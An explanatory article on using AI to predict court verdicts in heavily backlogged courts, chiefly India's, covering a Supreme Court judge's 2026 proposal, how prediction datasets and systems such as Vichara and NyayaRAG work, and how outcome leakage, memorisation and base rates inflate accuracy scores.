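# Predicting Judicial Outcomes with AI in Courts with Large Backlogs: Accuracy, Due Process and Access to Justice

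## What is judicial outcome prediction, and why do overloaded courts want it?

Judicial outcome prediction is the use of software to forecast how a court will decide a case. The forecast may be a category (an appeal succeeds or fails), a sum of money or the length of a sentence, and it often comes with an estimated probability. Researchers, who usually call the task legal judgment prediction, have worked on it for half a century. *Solving for Scale*, a chapter on AI in Indian courts by Pookkatt, Modi and Srivastava, cites an early example, a 1974 program by MacKay and Robillard that forecast whether Canadian tax law would treat the profit on a real estate sale as a capital gain. Newer systems learn from very large collections of past judgments. Systems that use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns to read and write prose from very large amounts of text, can also write a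 judgment to go with the forecast.

People easily mistake other court software for outcome prediction. A risk score, such as the one the COMPAS program gives to American judges, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, whereas outcome prediction forecasts what a court will do. India's Supreme Court has piloted a research assistant named SUPACE, which reads case files, extracts the issues and flags relevant earlier decisions. Justice Manmohan of that court, quoted by the Free Press Journal in November 2025, said it "will not give a judgment".

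Interest in going further and predicting the judgment itself is strongest where courts have a large backlog of undecided cases. India has more than 56 million such cases. In November 2026, Joymalya Bagchi, a judge on India's Supreme Court, proposed that judges in some kinds of case should see a predicted verdict before the lawyers begin to argue.

### Some law that the argument depends on

Most cases begin and end in a court of first instance, which hears the witnesses, reads the documents, decides what happened and applies the law. The losing side can often appeal by asking a higher court to correct a mistake. Appeal judges rarely hear witnesses and work mainly from the record and the lower court's judgment. In India the district and subordinate courts sit at the bottom, with 25 High Courts above them and the Supreme Court at the top. Predicting an appeal differs from predicting a new case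 because an appeal comes with a judge's written account of the facts, while in a new case the parties give rival accounts and no court has yet ruled on them.

A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts must follow or usually do. Under article 141 of India's constitution, the law the Supreme Court declares binds every other court in the country. Precedent also helps make it possible to forecast cases, because if courts treat similar cases alike, past decisions carry information about new ones.

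Judges must give the parties reasons as well as a result. A judgment has to set out the facts the judge accepted, the law, and the reasoning that connects them, so that the loser can see why they lost and an appeal court can find any error. SCC Online's *artificial intelligence in trial courts India legal analysis* calls reasons "the heart and soul of a judicial order" and a decision without them arbitrary. A forecast alone does not provide these reasons, even when it is correct.

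Due process is the right to put one's case to an impartial tribunal, to know and answer the other side's case, and to receive reasons. Indian lawyers call this natural justice. Article 21 of the constitution allows the state to take away life or personal liberty only by a "procedure established by law". The Supreme Court has read those words to require a fair and reasonable procedure, as Pookkatt and colleagues recount.

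Access to justice is people's practical ability to get a fair decision in a dispute at a cost and within a time they can bear. A court can follow every rule of due process and still fail to provide it if the hearing comes after twenty years or a party cannot afford a lawyer they need. India spends 6.46 rupees a year per person on legal aid. D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, said this would not buy a cup of tea, according to Jagran's Hindi report *एआई को सौंपें कोर्ट के 'नीरस' काम* (2026).

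### Five uses, from advice to decision

How much a forecast matters depends on who receives it and when, because the output of the same software, with the same accuracy, can serve as a private opinion or as a judgment.

The mildest use of judicial outcome prediction is to advise parties before filing. A claimant, or more often the claimant's lawyer or insurer, uses an estimate of the chances of winning to decide whether to sue, settle or give up. No judge sees the estimate, and usually the opponent does not either. It cannot change how a court decides a case, but it can change which cases reach court and how much the parties settle for. Pookkatt and colleagues note that companies have already begun to use predictive tools in legal work, so this use needs no permission from any court.

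Courts can also use software to decide the order in which they hear cases. The output goes to the court's registry, or to the judge who schedules hearings, and affects when a case is heard but formally leaves the result open. In practice, the parties are often fighting about time, since an order to stop a demolition is useless after the demolition. Sorting comes closer to deciding a case when it concerns whether the court will hear the case at all. Victor, a project of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court and the University of Brasília, analyses whether cases meet the constitutional conditions for admission to that court, and the case is over for a party whose appeal does not meet them.

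An advisory prediction goes to the judge, who still has to decide. It can come before argument, with the papers, or afterwards as a check. It can change the judge's starting point, including which side has to do the persuading and which points seem worth asking about. The court must separately decide whether to show the prediction to the parties, which matters because lawyers can only rebut a forecast that has been disclosed. Judges can also use AI without an official system. In 2023 a Colombian judge included a transcript of a conversation with ChatGPT in a ruling about an autistic child's medical treatment. DW reported that the judge described the chatbot's role as to "assist, not replace".

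A draft decision gives the judge a finished text, with an outcome and reasons, to sign, edit or reject, so the judge checks a decision instead of writing one. Pookkatt and colleagues describe a Chinese system that does this for theft and motor vehicle cases. Judges upload the complaint or the case file, and a model trained on 40 million judgments returns a preliminary judgment. Although the judge formally controls the whole decision, a draft shapes more of it than an advisory prediction does, because it also sets the order of the argument and the facts that the judgment mentions. The judge can easily miss a fact that the draft leaves out.

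Finally, a system can decide a case without a judge. The parties receive the outcome directly, and a human sees the case only if someone appeals, so the forecast itself changes the parties' legal position. Writers often give Estonia as the example, including Pookkatt and colleagues, who describe a tool for claims under 7,000 euros. However, Estonia's justice ministry said publicly in 2022 that it was not developing an AI judge. Writers have continued to use the example since then, but it is poor evidence that any country has already tried this with contested claims.

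### How long the queue is

The Indian figures come from the National Judicial Data Grid, a public database of cases, and ministers report them to parliament. The table combines the 2023 figures from Pookkatt and colleagues, written replies by India's Ministry of Law and Justice (2024, 2025), and the reply reported in Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir High Court Pendency Rises to 44,551 Cases* (2026).

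| Date | District and subordinate courts | High Courts | All courts, with the Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 44.0 million | 6.2 million | 50.2 million |
| August 2024 | 45.4 million | 6.0 million | 51.5 million |
| July 2025 | 46.7 million | 6.3 million | 53.1 million |
| July 2026 | 49.9 million | 6.5 million | 56.4 million |

Almost nine in ten pending cases are in the district and subordinate courts, where the facts are still in dispute. The Supreme Court, which receives most of the public attention, holds fewer than 100,000. The total grew by about 3.3 million in the last year of the table, twice the growth of the year before. (The press was still quoting 56.4 million in late November 2026. That is the law minister's July figure, which Chandrachud had cited in a speech.)

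A backlog grows whenever courts finish fewer cases than people file, even if filings fall. In India in 2020, lockdowns reduced the number of new cases but reduced the number of decisions by more. India also has few judges. Jagran's report of the Chandrachud speech gives 15 judges per million people and an average of 2,200 cases per district judge. A judge who sat 220 days a year would have to finish ten cases every sitting day to clear that many in a year, even if nobody filed a new one.

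Brazil has a larger backlog than India, with less than a sixth of the population. Its National Council of Justice counted about 80 million pending cases at the end of 2024, many of them proceedings to collect unpaid taxes. In England and Wales, the Crown Court, which tries serious crime, had about 78,000 open cases in mid-2025, roughly double the number before the pandemic. These totals are hard to compare because an inactive tax claim and a rape trial without a date each count as one case, and a large backlog that moves quickly may do less harm than a small one that moves slowly.

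The age of pending cases is a better guide to the harm. Bar and Bench's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years* (2026) reports that 81,275 cases in India's district and subordinate courts were more than 30 years old. In the Supreme Court, over 10,000 cases had waited for more than a decade, according to Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026) (a crore is ten million). Jagran's *न्याय के लिए दशकों तक इंतजार कर रही जनता* (2026) describes a health worker whose case was still waiting for a hearing after 22 years and who had to go to the Supreme Court about it. Over such a long period, witnesses die and documents disappear. Delay usually benefits whoever holds the money or land in the meantime, and an opponent who cannot afford to wait will accept a poor settlement.

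For people in jail, the wait is itself a punishment. India's National Crime Records Bureau counted about 573,000 prisoners at the end of 2022. About 434,000 of them, or three in four, were still presumed innocent under the law because their trials had not ended.

### Justice Bagchi's proposal

Justice Bagchi spoke on 21 November 2026 at a conference on technology and justice at Dharmashastra National Law University in Jabalpur. He said that with more than 50 million cases and the present number of judges, the courts would come nowhere near timely justice without "transformative interventions" through AI. Roy (2026), in *Supreme Court Justice Joymalya Bagchi bats for dedicated AI courts*, gives the fullest account of these interventions, which differ considerably in how far they go from advising towards deciding.

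One set concerns procedure. Parties who want an earlier hearing now apply to a judge, who must read and rule on each application. Justice Bagchi said this task "should be completely taken away from the human agency" and given to a system that weighs the age of the case, the best time to dispose of it and other considerations, such as whether it involves women. Software would also handle extensions of time, the filing of affidavits (sworn written statements) and the preparation of cases for hearing.

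Justice Bagchi proposed AI courts open around the clock for divorces that both spouses want, because such cases waste judges' time on "completely non-adjudicatory exercises". The proposal has some merit, since the spouses have no dispute for a judge to settle. But Section 13B of the Hindu Marriage Act, which governs most such divorces in India, requires the court to hear the parties, make whatever inquiry it thinks fit and satisfy itself that what they have stated is true. The hearing gives a wife whose family has pushed her into signing a chance to say so. Software can check the dates and signatures at any hour, but the case for a court without a judge depends on whether it can also notice that one spouse is frightened.

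The third proposal is outcome prediction itself. In cheque dishonour cases, land acquisition matters and commercial suits to recover money, AI would give the judge a predicted verdict before the hearing. Justice Bagchi said, "Let the argument start from there."

The choice of cases seems sensible. Writing a cheque that bounces can be a crime in India, and the evidence is mostly on paper: the cheque, the bank's slip refusing it, and a written demand for payment, after which the drawer has fifteen days to pay. The law also presumes that the drawer wrote the cheque to meet a debt unless the drawer shows otherwise. Land acquisition cases are often about how much compensation the state owes, and one road or dam can produce hundreds of them over neighbouring plots. Recovery suits depend on contracts, invoices and bank records. Within each type, the facts of one case also closely resemble those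 of the next, and past decisions are most informative when cases are alike.

Justice Bagchi also set limits. *AI Can Handle Divorce Cases, SC Judge Makes an Interesting Proposal* (Kumar, 2026) quotes him as saying, "What we need is AI-assisted adjudication and not AI-driven adjudication." The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported him as saying that AI may come into the courtroom but should not take the judge's seat. These limits are hard to reconcile with a divorce court that has no judge, or with early-hearing requests handled without human involvement. Justice Bagchi probably does not count those tasks as adjudication, so the limits cover only contested cases, where the prediction would remain advice. Much would then depend on who decides that a matter is routine, and when, because a cheque case can look routine until the defendant says that the signature is forged.

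The argument for prediction is strongest when prediction is compared with what litigants have now. A careful judge with a free afternoon would probably do better than any forecast, but very few of the 56 million cases will get one soon. If most cheque cases end the same way, a judge who knows this at the outset can spend ten minutes on each ordinary case and an hour on one where the defendant has a real defence. Lawyers could also go straight to whatever makes their case unusual.

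Consistency is the second attraction. Two neighbours who lose similar plots to the same road may receive different compensation because they came before different judges. A forecast based on thousands of earlier awards would at least make the difference visible, and would give a judge departing from the pattern a reason to explain why. The third attraction is cost. Once a system exists, each extra forecast costs very little compared with another judge, who needs a salary, a courtroom and staff. For a party without a lawyer, in a country that spends so little on legal aid, a free estimate of their chances might be the only advice available.

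All of this depends on the forecast being right nearly all the time in cases that courts treat as routine, though the forecast doesn't have to be better than a judge. It also depends on judges using the time they save to decide more cases, and nobody can tell from the size of the backlog whether they will.

Other senior Indian judges have proposed different ways for AI to relieve the courts. According to the Free Press Journal, Justice Manmohan estimated that AI could resolve over 60 per cent of pending cases if routine litigation were automated. He suggested that software group thousands of similar cases so that a judge could dispose of them all with one ruling. Chandrachud would keep AI further from the decision. A week after the Jabalpur speech, the former Chief Justice argued that judges lose their time to transcription, translation, listing and checking filings for defects. Prokerala's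 *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the best use of AI in a court is the boring one". Some of this is already under way. The AI Justice Atlas, a survey of AI in justice systems, lists automated case handling, legal research and translation among Indian courts' current uses of AI.

Justice N. V. Anjaria of the Supreme Court said in September 2026 that AI can find patterns across hundreds of cases but cannot determine what should happen in a particular one (Prokerala, *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker*, 2026). Justice Surya Kant, before becoming Chief Justice of India, called courts without judges neither feasible nor desirable (Malik, *Judge-less courts not feasible, says Justice Surya Kant on AI's role*). The Supreme Court's draft regulations of 3 June 2026 would prohibit the use of AI to determine judicial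 outcomes (Sahdev, *Supreme Court AI rules*, 2026). At the Jabalpur conference, Alpesh Kogje, Chief Justice of the Madhya Pradesh High Court, warned that AI must not put new barriers between ordinary people and the courts (Pahwa, *AI Must Not Create New Barriers For Common Man To Access Justice*, 2026).

The proposal largely leaves out the people whom delay hurts most. The software would forecast cheque, land and divorce cases, so someone in jail awaiting trial for robbery or murder would benefit only if judges used the time it saved them to hear criminal trials.

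## How does a system get from a case file to a predicted outcome?

Software that predicts verdicts needs examples of verdicts to learn from, and the only examples that exist in bulk are published judgments. Most of these systems therefore learn from finished cases, although a court would want to use them on pending ones.

In an invented case, the state takes two acres from a farmer, Kamla Devi, to build a bypass, and a district court sets her compensation at 600,000 rupees an acre. She appeals to the High Court, asking for a million rupees an acre and a separate payment for twenty mango trees that stood on the land. The High Court raises the rate to 700,000 rupees but awards nothing for the trees, because she has produced no evidence of their value.

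### Turning judgments into data

Researchers start by collecting judgments, which in India usually come from Indian Kanoon, a search engine for legal documents. *ILDC for CJPE* (Malik, Sanjay and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC), a set of 34,816 Supreme Court judgments from 1947 to April 2020. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) still describes it as the standard benchmark for software that processes Indian legal text. Nigam, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Judgment Reimagined*, added a second collection, PredEx, which also covers the High Courts. They drew about 20,000 judgments at random and kept 15,222, dropping some that were very short and some whose decision was hard to locate. Ten law students spent nineteen months marking the passages that mattered most to each judge's reasoning.

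Both collections come from the higher courts, but most of India's backlog is in the lower courts. The only cheque cases a system can learn from in these collections are those that someone has taken to a higher court.

Next, the researchers label each result, normally 1 if the court accepted the appeal and 0 if it dismissed it. One appeal can contain several claims with different results. *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) explains that the full version of ILDC labels a judgment "accept" if at least one claim succeeds. Kamla Devi's appeal is therefore labeled 1.

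The researchers then remove the part of the judgment that announces the result, because otherwise the software could just look for the words "appeal dismissed". Kamla Devi's judgment would lose its last line, "The appeal is partly allowed." The facts, the arguments and the judge's reasoning stay, perhaps including the sentence that sets the rate at 700,000 rupees.

A model can only calculate with numbers, so the remaining text has to be converted into them. The oldest method is to count words and phrases. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) did this for British employment tribunal cases, using the 5,000 most common three-word phrases and giving more importance to those that occur in fewer documents. A simple classifier then learns a weight for each phrase, based on whether it tends to appear in winning or losing cases.

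Newer models take in the text itself, broken into tokens (words or pieces of words), but only up to a fixed length. The average PredEx judgment has about 4,500 tokens and the longest has more than 117,000. For LLMs that could take in only 4,096 tokens, Nigam and colleagues used the last 1,000 words of each judgment. They chose the end because Malik and colleagues got their best results from the last 512 tokens, probably because judges tend to put their conclusions there.

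Some researchers deliberately narrow the input. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) describes a classifier that picks out the sentences stating the facts. The researchers then added statutes and precedents to those sentences. The result is closer to what a judge has at the start of a case, but it still contains the judge's version of the facts. *LexPilot* (2026) makes the related criticism that prediction methods generally assume a professional has written the description of the case. Without a lawyer, Kamla Devi might have written her own description and sent the court two pages about the mango trees.

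The researchers can then train a model or prompt one. To train a model, they adjust its internal numbers on thousands of labelled cases until its outputs match the labels. To prompt one, they give a general-purpose LLM written instructions, sometimes with a few solved examples. On the PredEx test set, where guessing would score 50%, training older and smaller models worked much better. The best of them, RoBERTa, was right in 78% of cases, while the LLMs scored between 52% and 58%, with or without extra training.

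Finally, the system produces its label and an explanation. In ILDC, the explanation is the sentences in the judgment that lead to the predicted decision. Later systems generate the explanation as new text. Exploration Lab's *Court Judgment Prediction with Explanation (CJPE)* states that the purpose is to aid judges, not replace them.

A few researchers avoid judgments altogether. For *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) collected 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 American civil cases and made a new forecast at each filing, using only what was on the record by then. An LLM answered a fixed set of questions about every document, such as what the plaintiff wanted and which motions were pending. The system also found the earlier cases with the most similar records and calculated how often the plaintiffs had won. A model built from many small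 decision trees combined 98 such features into probabilities of a win, a loss and a settlement. It was right for 61% of documents, compared with 45% for always guessing the most common outcome.

The five most useful features were all win rates in similar earlier cases. An experienced lawyer would estimate Kamla Devi's chances in much the same way, by finding out what the court gave her neighbours along the bypass. This design seems right for a court that wants to forecast pending cases. But researchers can rarely get filings in bulk, as Watson and colleagues note, so most still use judgments.

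### What one label leaves out

Kamla Devi asked for 400,000 rupees more per acre and got 100,000. Her case would have the same label, "accepted", if she had received the full million or if her rate had risen by a single rupee. In land acquisition, one of the fields Justice Bagchi has in mind, the judge mostly has to decide an amount, and a forecast of "accepted" does not include one.

The label also leaves out the claim she lost. If winning one claim counts as winning the appeal, an appellant who makes five claims is more likely to be labelled a winner than one who makes a single claim, so the label partly reflects the number of claims. A system could learn this pattern and appear to be predicting from the merits.

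Outcomes can also be labelled claim by claim. Watson and colleagues found 33,158 claims in 13,253 tribunal judgments, about 2.5 per judgment, and labelled each one as a win, a loss or "other". Nearly 12% of claims were "other", which includes results such as an order to submit more evidence. With only two labels, these would have to be counted as wins or losses, or left out. Labelling each claim takes more work than labelling each judgment. An LLM labelled about 32,000 claims, and a human expert labelled the 1,128 in the test set.

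Settlements are also missing from collections of judgments, because a case that settles usually leaves no judgment. In the American sample, 34% of cases settled. Indian law also allows the parties to settle a cheque case, so a system trained only on judgments would miss a common way for such a case to end.

### From word counts to language models

Prediction methods have changed quickly in the past ten years. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues built a classifier that used word counts to tell from the text of European Court of Human Rights judgments whether the court had found a violation, with about 79% accuracy. Two years later Chinese researchers released CAIL2018, a dataset of about 2.7 million criminal cases labelled with the charge, the article of law and the prison term, and other researchers built systems that predicted all three together. *When Large Language Models Meet Law*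 (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from about 2019 to models such as Legal-BERT, which interpret each word in context and are trained on large amounts of legal text before they are trained on outcomes. LLMs came next, and *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) lists early experiments in which GPT-2 simulated US Supreme Court rulings better than chance and GPT-3 beat earlier models on Chinese criminal cases without being given any solved examples. On European and Swiss cases, LLMs without examples still did worse than models trained for the task. The newest systems, such as *LegalEvolver* (2026), use agents, which are LLMs that carry out a series of steps on their own.

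### One appeal through Vichara

*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) presents a system for Indian appeals that divides the work into six stages.

First, a classifier gives each sentence of the judgment one of seven roles: facts, ruling by the lower court, argument, statute, precedent, reasons for the decision, or ruling by the present court. It labels the sentence about the district court's 600,000 rupees as a ruling by the lower court, and "We fix the rate at 700,000 rupees" as a ruling by the present court.

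From the second stage on, an LLM follows written instructions, without extra training. It uses the sentences marked as facts to fill in a form with six entries. The form lists Kamla Devi as the appellant, the state as the respondent, and the price of the land and trees as the issue. It also records that she wants a million rupees an acre and payment for the trees, that the state wants the district court's figure to stand, and that the High Court is deciding the appeal.

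In the third stage the LLM goes through the judgment in pieces and lists its "decision points", meaning every ruling on an issue. For each one it records who made the ruling, the outcome, whether the ruling came from the court now hearing the appeal, and the reasons and date if the text gives them. When the judgment has no numbered or bulleted points, the pieces are 1,000 tokens long, because longer ones gave worse results. Kamla Devi's judgment has three decision points: the district court set 600,000 rupees, the High Court raised this to 700,000, and the High Court refused compensation for the trees.

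The fourth stage discards the district court's decision. The LLM then summarizes what the High Court ordered, using the two remaining decisions, the form from the second stage, and the last sentence that the classifier marked as a ruling by the present court. In the fifth stage, it compares this summary with what Kamla Devi wanted. She got part of it, and the instructions count partial success as success, so the prediction is 1.

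In the sixth stage, the LLM writes an explanation under five headings: facts, legal issues, applicable law and precedents, reasoning, and predicted conclusion. In Kamla Devi's case, the explanation would probably discuss the prices of nearby plots and end with "Appeal allowed", with the refusal about the trees somewhere in the middle.

The fifth stage compares what the appellant asked for with what the court gave. This could be useful for sorting an archive of old judgments, but a pending appeal has no ruling to summarise. Removing the closing order from an old judgment does not solve the problem, because the remaining text can still reveal the outcome. In Nair and Anish's published example, an old dispute about sales tax on standing timber, the input contains no final order on the tax claim, but it ends with the court's conclusion that the timber counted as goods, which settles the question.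 In the same example, the LLM (GPT-4o mini) wrongly recorded the respondent as "the Court" at the second stage.

Nair and Anish tested Vichara on the 3,044 PredEx cases reserved for testing, half of them successful appeals by design, and on 56 Supreme Court cases from ILDC for which legal experts had written explanations. They ran it with four small LLMs. On the PredEx cases, it was right 81.6% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, 76.9% with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 71.7% with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 69.4% with Mistral-7B. INLegalLlama, which had additional training on Indian legal documents, had scored 76.1%, so two of the four general models, given careful instructions, did better than the specialised one.

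The ILDC set has only 56 cases, too few to rank the models, whose scores work out to 45, 44, 43 and 42 correct answers. Nair and Anish also used this set to test Vichara with one stage removed at a time. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point without the sentence roles and by almost nine, or about five cases, without the decision points. Even with so few cases, this suggests that Vichara's accuracy depends heavily on finding the court's own rulings in the text.

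### Looking up the law

Vichara works from one judgment at a time, whereas a judge would also consult the statute and earlier decisions. In *NyayaRAG*, Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues (2025) tried to add these sources with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents and puts them in the prompt along with the case. The LLM can then use the text of the law and does not have to rely on what it learned in training.

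They collected 56,387 Supreme Court judgments up to April 2024 and tested the system on about 5,000 of them. One LLM summarised each judgment. They could add to the summary the statutes or precedents that the judgment cites, or the three most similar judgments in the collection. To find similar judgments, the software turns each one into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. For Kamla Devi, the statute might be section 23 of the old Land Acquisition Act of 1894, which lists what a court must consider when it sets compensation, and the similar judgments might be other disputes over land for roads. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) then gave a label and an explanation.

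The table gives the percentage of correct predictions that Nigam and colleagues report. The first column of results covers judgments in which every petition had the same outcome, and the second also includes judgments with mixed outcomes.

| Input | Same outcome | Mixed outcomes included |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the judgment | 62.3 | 53.1 |
| Summary and statutes | 67.1 | 60.4 |
| Summary and cited precedents | 61.7 | 57.5 |
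| Summary, statutes and cited precedents | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| Facts only | 51.1 | 53.7 |
| Facts, statutes and cited precedents | 50.6 | 52.6 |

Adding statutes to the summary improved accuracy by five to seven percentage points, while adding cited precedents helped only with mixed outcomes. With the facts alone, the model did little better than a coin toss, and adding the law to the facts did not help. The table omits the results for similar judgments because their published accuracy figures are the ones for cited precedents in reverse order, which looks like a copying error. The search for similar cases is the part of the design most like a lawyer's research, but the published figures don't show whether it worked.

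The improvement from statutes is also less useful than it looks. The statutes and precedents are the ones the judge chose to cite, so in a new case somebody would first have to find them. The gains appear only where the model has a summary of the judgment, and those summaries were supposed to include the court's ruling. Anyone who had read the ruling should score far higher than 62%, so either the summaries often left it out or the model was too weak to use it.

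Some of the published outputs suggest the model is weak. In a family property dispute, when the researchers added cited precedents, the model's explanation turned to someone's right to a job from a selection list. When they added statutes as well, the model labelled the case "rejected" but then wrote that the appeal was accepted.

### The strongest models of 2026

By late 2026 all these test models were far behind the best available. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, and the other models in Vichara and NyayaRAG have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single graphics card. The strongest current models can read a very long judgment whole and reason at length before answering, so they would probably have little trouble finding the High Court's ruling in Kamla Devi's judgment. Finding it would raise Vichara's score without making it better at forecasting.

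Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 110 decided US Supreme Court cases. Each model received a summary of the facts and a yes-or-no legal question. On average, the models' answers matched the Court's in 91% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 reached 97%. Always giving the more common answer would have matched the Court in 57% of cases. Zheng and colleagues attribute the high accuracy mostly to recall. The decisions are well known, and the models had probably seen the outcomes in their training data.

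The researchers then asked the models to predict how one particular justice, whose name they withheld, would decide the case, which is harder to answer from memory of the result. The models received a profile of the justice that an LLM had built from the justice's earlier opinions. It covered fourteen points, such as whether the justice prefers the literal text of a law or its purpose. Every case had one majority opinion and one dissent, so a model that repeated the Court's answer would be right half the time. The models averaged 62%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did best with 71%. They were right about 83% of the time for justices who wrote for the majority but only 41% for dissenters, so the Court's actual answer still seems to have influenced their predictions. The profiles clearly carried some information, but 62% is a modest result for models of this strength, and the test covered a small group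 of famous judges with long written records.

There is less evidence for India. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) describes a test of leading models on the country's law school entrance exams, judicial service exams and the exam for advocates who file cases in the Supreme Court. Good marks on these exams would show knowledge of the law, but not whether a model can predict how a court will treat a disputed signature. Nobody appears to have published a test of the strongest 2026 models on Indian appeals or on cheque cases in the district courts. A fair test would use cases decided after the model's training ended and give the model only the papers filed before the decision.

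## How accurate are the forecasts when the answer is not in the input?

Very few published tests keep the answer out of the input. In *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found that 12 of them did. Most of the others used judgments, which are written after the outcome is known.

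In true forecasting, a system gets only material that existed before the decision. In outcome identification, it has to find the outcome in a text that contains it or strong hints of it. Both tasks produce the same kinds of labels and percentages, so readers cannot tell from a table of results which task the researchers set. Researchers use the term "leakage" for information about the outcome that has slipped into the input.

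Leakage can survive careful editing. If researchers deleted the last line of Kamla Devi's judgment and the sentence that sets her new rate, the judge's account of the facts would remain, and the judge wrote that account to support a decision. The judge refused her money for the mango trees and records that she produced no evidence of their value. A judge who had awarded the money might have described the trees' age and yearly crop. Judges are right to write this way, because a judgment is supposed to set out the facts that matter to the result, but neither party knew before the hearing which facts those would be.

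An LLM can also have memorised the answer during training. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, illustrate this problem, called contamination, with the original GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021. It solved most of the problems that a coding competition site had published before that date and failed on later ones, so it had probably memorised at least parts of the solutions. Judgments are public too, and memorisation probably explains most of the 91% that leading models scored on famous US Supreme Court cases. Kapoor and colleagues add that a model may be contaminated even if its scores show no such drop, and outsiders cannot check because developers keep the training data secret.

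### What a score is worth

Even without leakage, an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs anyway. If a court dismisses 700 of 1,000 appeals, a program that always predicts dismissal, without reading anything, is 70% accurate but never identifies a successful appeal.

Macro F1 corrects for this by scoring each outcome separately and taking the plain average of the scores. Precision is the share of predictions of an outcome that are right, and recall is the share of cases with that outcome that the system predicts correctly. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. For dismissals, the program has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or 0.82. For successful appeals its F1 is 0, so its macro F1 is 0.41.

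The table compares this program with an invented system that can partly tell the appeals apart.

| | Always "dismissed" | A system that distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals it gets right (of 700) | 700 | 560 |
| Successful appeals it gets right (of 300) | 0 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 71% |
| F1 for dismissals | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| F1 for successful appeals | 0 | 0.51 |
| Macro F1 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

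The two are almost equally accurate, but only the second could help anybody decide which appeals need a longer hearing.

### Employment tribunals with the giveaways removed

Watson and colleagues tried to measure how much leakage adds to a score. For each British employment tribunal claim, their models received an LLM's summary of the facts, averaging about 80 tokens, and a short description of the claim, such as "discrimination due to age". The researchers who made the summaries had designed the instructions to exclude the outcome. But two human experts checked the 1,128 test claims, and at least one of them thought the text revealed the result in 289, about a quarter. All but one of the standard classifiers scored higher on those claims than on the rest.

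Watson and colleagues then looked for the phrases responsible. From the 5,000 three-word phrases their best classifier used, an LLM picked out 200 that seemed to reveal the result, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". They hid these phrases in the test cases, then removed them before training, and finally trained a classifier on these phrases alone. The table gives macro F1 multiplied by 100. The last row gives the score of law PhD students specialising in employment law, who made predictions from the same summaries.

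| Who or what made the prediction | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Classifier with all 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Same classifier, with the 200 phrases hidden in the test cases | 60.9 |
| Classifier retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.6 |
| Classifier trained on the 200 phrases alone | 56.1 |
| Law PhD students | about 51 |

Retraining without the giveaways lowered the score by less than one point, and a model given only the giveaways outscored the students. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use such shortcuts when they are available but still find a useful signal without them, and that researchers can keep using judgments if they audit them first.

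The small fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list of 200 phrases is unreliable. A law professor and a PhD candidate independently sorted a sample of 30 phrases into leakage and no leakage. They agreed on 73%. The LLM agreed with the professor on 53%, about what random guessing would achieve. Many phrases that reveal the outcome therefore probably remained among the other 4,800, and the retrained classifier could still use them.

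The list also contains phrases that do not reveal the outcome. One of the strongest signs of a win was "unauthorised deduction from", the start of the name of a common claim about unpaid wages, which a claimant would write on the form when first filing. The score of 56.1 must therefore come partly from legitimate information, such as how often people win wage claims. Deleting phrases also cannot restore the facts that the judge chose to leave out.

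A better experiment would train a model on the forms that the employee and the employer send in at the start, but researchers can hardly ever get them. Medvedeva and colleagues did something similar in 2021 for the European Court of Human Rights. According to Watson and colleagues, performance dropped when the models worked from documents written before the judgment instead of the judgment's own summary. They object that such documents may be incomplete, so part of the drop may come from missing facts rather than the removal of leakage. This is a fair objection to using the drop as a measure of leakage, but a court's forecasting system would have to work from the same incomplete documents, so it would lack both the missing facts and the leaked information.

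*The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark from an overlapping team, compared models with people at predicting the outcomes of whole cases. The four possible outcomes were that the claimant wins, partly wins, loses, or "other". Two PhD candidates in employment law predicted 1,371 cases from short statements of the facts and claims, and were right 69% of the time on average. The best model, a version of T5 that the researchers had trained on about 12,000 cases, was right 62% of the time. GPT-4, now several generations old, was right about 54% of the time. Always answering "loses" would have been right 45% of the time.

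The experts' lead over T5 was smaller than it first appears. They agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). On the cases they had marked as hard to predict, the experts were right 48% of the time and T5 54%. Counting wins and partial wins as one outcome raised accuracy to 81% for the experts and 72% for T5, so much of the difficulty lay in telling a full win from a partial one.

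The ranking of the models also depends on the measure. Xie and colleagues' headline F-scores, 0.67 for the experts and 0.56 for T5, weight each outcome by how common it is. Macro F1, which counts all four outcomes equally, is about 0.48 for the experts, 0.44 for GPT-4 and 0.38 for T5 when calculated from their published figures. T5 does badly because it found only 7% of the partial wins. The macro averages are shaky because only 11 cases had the outcome "other", but a court that cared about partial wins would have chosen the wrong model from the headline scores.

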